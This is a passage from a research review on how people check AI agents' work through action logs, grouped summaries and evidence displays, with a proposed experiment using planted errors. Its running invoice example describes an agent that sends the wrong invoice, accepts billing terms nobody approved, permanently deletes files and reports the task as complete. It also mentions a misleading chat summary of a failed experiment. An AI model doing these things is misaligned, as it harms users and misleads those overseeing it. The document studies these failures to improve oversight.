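|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 11 |
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 24 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 0 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with both displays. Accuracy was slightly higher with the grouped log only because participants accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the raw log.

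Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. In everyday use, people might rely more on the display and catch fewer errors.

The check marks could explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a green check mark. In the invoice run, such a list might show a check mark beside "September's invoice attached".

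### Why a reasonable process is convincing

In the second study, six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A sensible sequence of steps is good evidence that the agent understood the task but weak evidence that it carried out each step correctly. Suppose 25% of runs fail, and the process looks reasonable in every successful run and in 80% of the failed ones. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the probability of failure only from 25% to about 21% (0.20 / 0.95).

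Grouping may make this problem worse. "Sign in", "Download the September invoice" and "Email the invoice to Priya" are the steps that most people would take. If a labeler describes the usual purpose of such actions, failed runs will look even more like successful ones, and a reasonable process will be even weaker evidence of success.

Showing the agent's process also helps people find errors, so removing it from the display isn't a good solution. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. A flowchart can reveal a missing step, but it may not reveal that the agent did a step badly. Several participants also found the other two displays confusing because they couldn't tell how the evidence fitted into the agent's work.

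In the third study, participants mentioned a reasonable process less often when they accepted wrong answers. But many checked only what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. A reader of the invoice summary could do the same by confirming Priya's address without opening the attachment.

### Finding facts

In the user study from *AgentGUI*, eight people each examined two recorded agent runs, one in AgentGUI and the other in the agent's own dashboard. In each run, the agent had either trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions per run on topics such as what the agent did, how much time it spent and which files it produced.

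Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

These results are good evidence that a display can make facts easier to find. But the participants knew what they were looking for, and the questions came with guidance on where to look. Someone checking the invoice run isn't given a question like "Which files did the agent delete?", which implies that a deletion took place.

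The study of Atlas, which arranges a research agent's work as a tree, relied on participants' own ratings. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with a chat workspace. On a scale from 0 to 20, their median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. The chat workspace also recorded the directions the agent had rejected or postponed, but participants had trouble finding them in the long transcript.

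Suh and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the runs correctly, so the ratings could partly reflect confidence. However, six people also used Atlas for about a week on their own research, and one of them found a misleading chat summary. It suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

### Checking the evidence behind an answer

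*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a display that shows evidence instead of a full account of the agent's work. HANSEL selects the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and opens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. If an agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, for example, the reader can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

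Fourteen people each checked eight answers from an agent, four with HANSEL and four with a display that gave the answer and links to its sources. Both displays included a record of every step. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer, not just notice the error.

| Outcome | HANSEL | Answer with source links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
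| Correct when the agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time savings and the increase in confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. The results resemble those of the third Magentic-UI study, where a better display also saved time and raised confidence but did little to improve error detection.

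Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted its answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

The method also works better for questions than for tasks that change something. In 96 agent runs, Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the steps helped support the final answer. Most of the others loaded pages, scrolled, failed or belonged to abandoned plans. Leaving them out saves time when the result is an apartment listing. In the invoice run, however, the new billing terms and the deletion don't support the claim that Priya received the invoice, so a similar selection could omit both.

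### Whether readers open the groups

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted an overview that let them open the details. One participant in the first study described using the summaries for an initial inspection and clicking into one "if I see signs of inaccuracy", but a reader would see no such sign in a label that leaves out a deletion.

Direct links seem to help readers check the evidence. Only half of the participants in the second Magentic-UI study used the full text record. In the third, where the list linked to specific passages, everyone used it at some point. HANSEL's users went to the evidence pages immediately after reading the agent's answer in 54 of 56 cases.

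These links lead to evidence for a particular claim. A link from "Download the September invoice" would probably take the reader to event 5, where the file name might show the wrong month. It would not take them to the deletion at event 8.

Readers can also miss a problem after opening the details. Every participant in the third study consulted the full record, but together they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. Some participants in the second study opened one screenshot and overlooked others that supported the same claim. None of the studies compared the same groups with and without the option to open the details, so they can't show how many errors this option helps people catch.

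### Checking afterward or taking part

Some researchers think better displays of finished work can be enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that people use agents to avoid tedious work, so a system that requires constant attention defeats that purpose. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other things while the agent worked and return later to review the result.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* takes the opposite position, that oversight requires "active participation in decisions as they are made". An agent's choices build on one another, so an error visible at one step may be hard to find in the finished spreadsheet. Users who follow the work can also compare each step with what they would have done.

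The paper tested this argument with Pista, the spreadsheet agent that pauses at important changes. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| Outcome | Pista | Summary at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

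Participants gave significantly fuller explanations with Pista, which is good evidence that they understood the work better. The evidence that it helped them find errors is weaker, because the difference in issues detected is small and the count includes issues that the tool itself flagged. Participants said they caught problems they would otherwise have missed, but the study did not test this directly.

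Pista also differed from the other version by explaining each step, displaying the formulas and letting participants edit a single step. To find out whether taking part mattered, the researchers would need a third version that showed the same steps, explanations and formulas after the agent had finished.

Participation can also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more because its steps were visible, and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

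According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small deviations become serious failures. But they don't place the whole burden on the individual user.

In practice, people combine the two approaches. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored its work and reviewed the results. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of oversight strategy for agents that operate a computer.

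The best approach probably depends on whether the user can undo the action. If an agent picks the wrong apartment listing, the user loses only some time by checking later. But even with a perfect summary, the user can't recall the message to Priya or restore the deleted files. It would make sense for the agent to pause before accepting the terms, deleting the files and sending the message, and to leave the rest for a later summary.

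Users still need good labels when the system pauses for approval. A user who sees "Continue signing in?" is likely to approve the new billing terms without knowing it. Even the people who had to approve every action in the simulated workday let some unwanted ones through.

### Studies with planted errors

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in the grouping of an action log and tested whether readers notice them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses a related problem with a benchmark, AgentMonBench, that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices an agent did not bring to the user's attention and locate the evidence for them. The benchmark does not test what people understand from a summary.

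In the closest experiment with human readers, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it. A passed check, like a reassuring label, is true but covers only part of what happened.

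Participants were almost as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, at 3.49 for missed faults and 4.14 for fixed ones. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

Three other results matter for anyone planning a similar test of grouping:

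- **Tasks:** Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a test with a single log could give a very misleading result.
- **Skill:** Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no clear difference.
- **Order:** When a hidden fault came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful only briefly.

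### A direct test of grouping errors

Most of these studies changed the whole interface, including its layout, links, explanations and amount of detail. To isolate the effect of grouping errors, an experiment would have to show the same log in the same interface and change only the steps or their labels.

The invoice run could be one of several logs, but it would need many more ordinary events, because anyone can read 12 events in full. The researchers would tell participants that the user had asked only for September's invoice to go to Priya, so that both the August file and the deletion would count as errors.

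| Version | Events 4–5 | Events 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Five separate events, with file names | (continued) |
| Correct grouping | Download August's invoice | Permanently delete twelve files |
| Planted merge | Download August's invoice and permanently delete twelve files | (same step) |
| False label | Download September's invoice | Permanently delete twelve files |
| Hidden deletion | Download August's invoice | Open the Downloads folder |

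All the grouped versions would label the last step "Email the invoice to Priya". If this label mentioned August, participants could spot the false label by comparing the two steps.

The planted merge keeps both facts in its label, so it tests only the missing boundary. The merged step in the original automatic summary also had an incomplete and false label, so a reader's failure to notice the deletion couldn't be traced to any one fault. A further version could combine the faults to see whether they do more harm together.

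Each grouped version would come in two forms, and participants could open the groups in only one of them. The researchers should assign these forms at random. If they only compared participants who chose to open a group with those who didn't, any difference might exist because careful people open more groups. They should also record which groups each participant opens before answering.

Participants would first write down anything the agent had done wrong. They would then answer factual questions, such as whether the agent had deleted any files. These questions would come second because they could reveal the errors. Participants would also rate their confidence and thoroughness, and the software would record their time. Some logs should contain no errors by the agent, since otherwise a participant who rejected every log would get a perfect score.

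The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 50% of people find an error with one version and 70% find it with another. The number needed for each version is:

n = [z₁√(2p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7 and p is their average, 0.6. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. The result is about 93 people per condition, if each person judges one log. With 12 people per condition, the chance of detecting the same difference would be about 16%.

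A starting point of 50% is plausible. Participants using the ordinary Magentic-UI record caught 54% of wrong answers, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 39% of the hidden faults.

The raw log and the two forms of each grouped version make nine conditions, which would require 837 people. Comparing each of the three planted errors with the correct grouping would also require a stricter test, because more comparisons make a chance difference more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by three raises the sample from 93 to about 125 people per condition. Testing whether opening groups helps more with one kind of error than another would require an even larger sample.

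If each person judged several logs, fewer participants would be needed, but someone who finds one planted error may look harder for the next. The researchers would therefore need to vary the order of the logs and place error-free logs between those with errors.

A smaller experiment could start with the hidden deletion, the most serious of the planted errors for someone checking an agent's work. It would compare the correct grouping with the two forms of that error, and would need 279 participants, 93 per condition.
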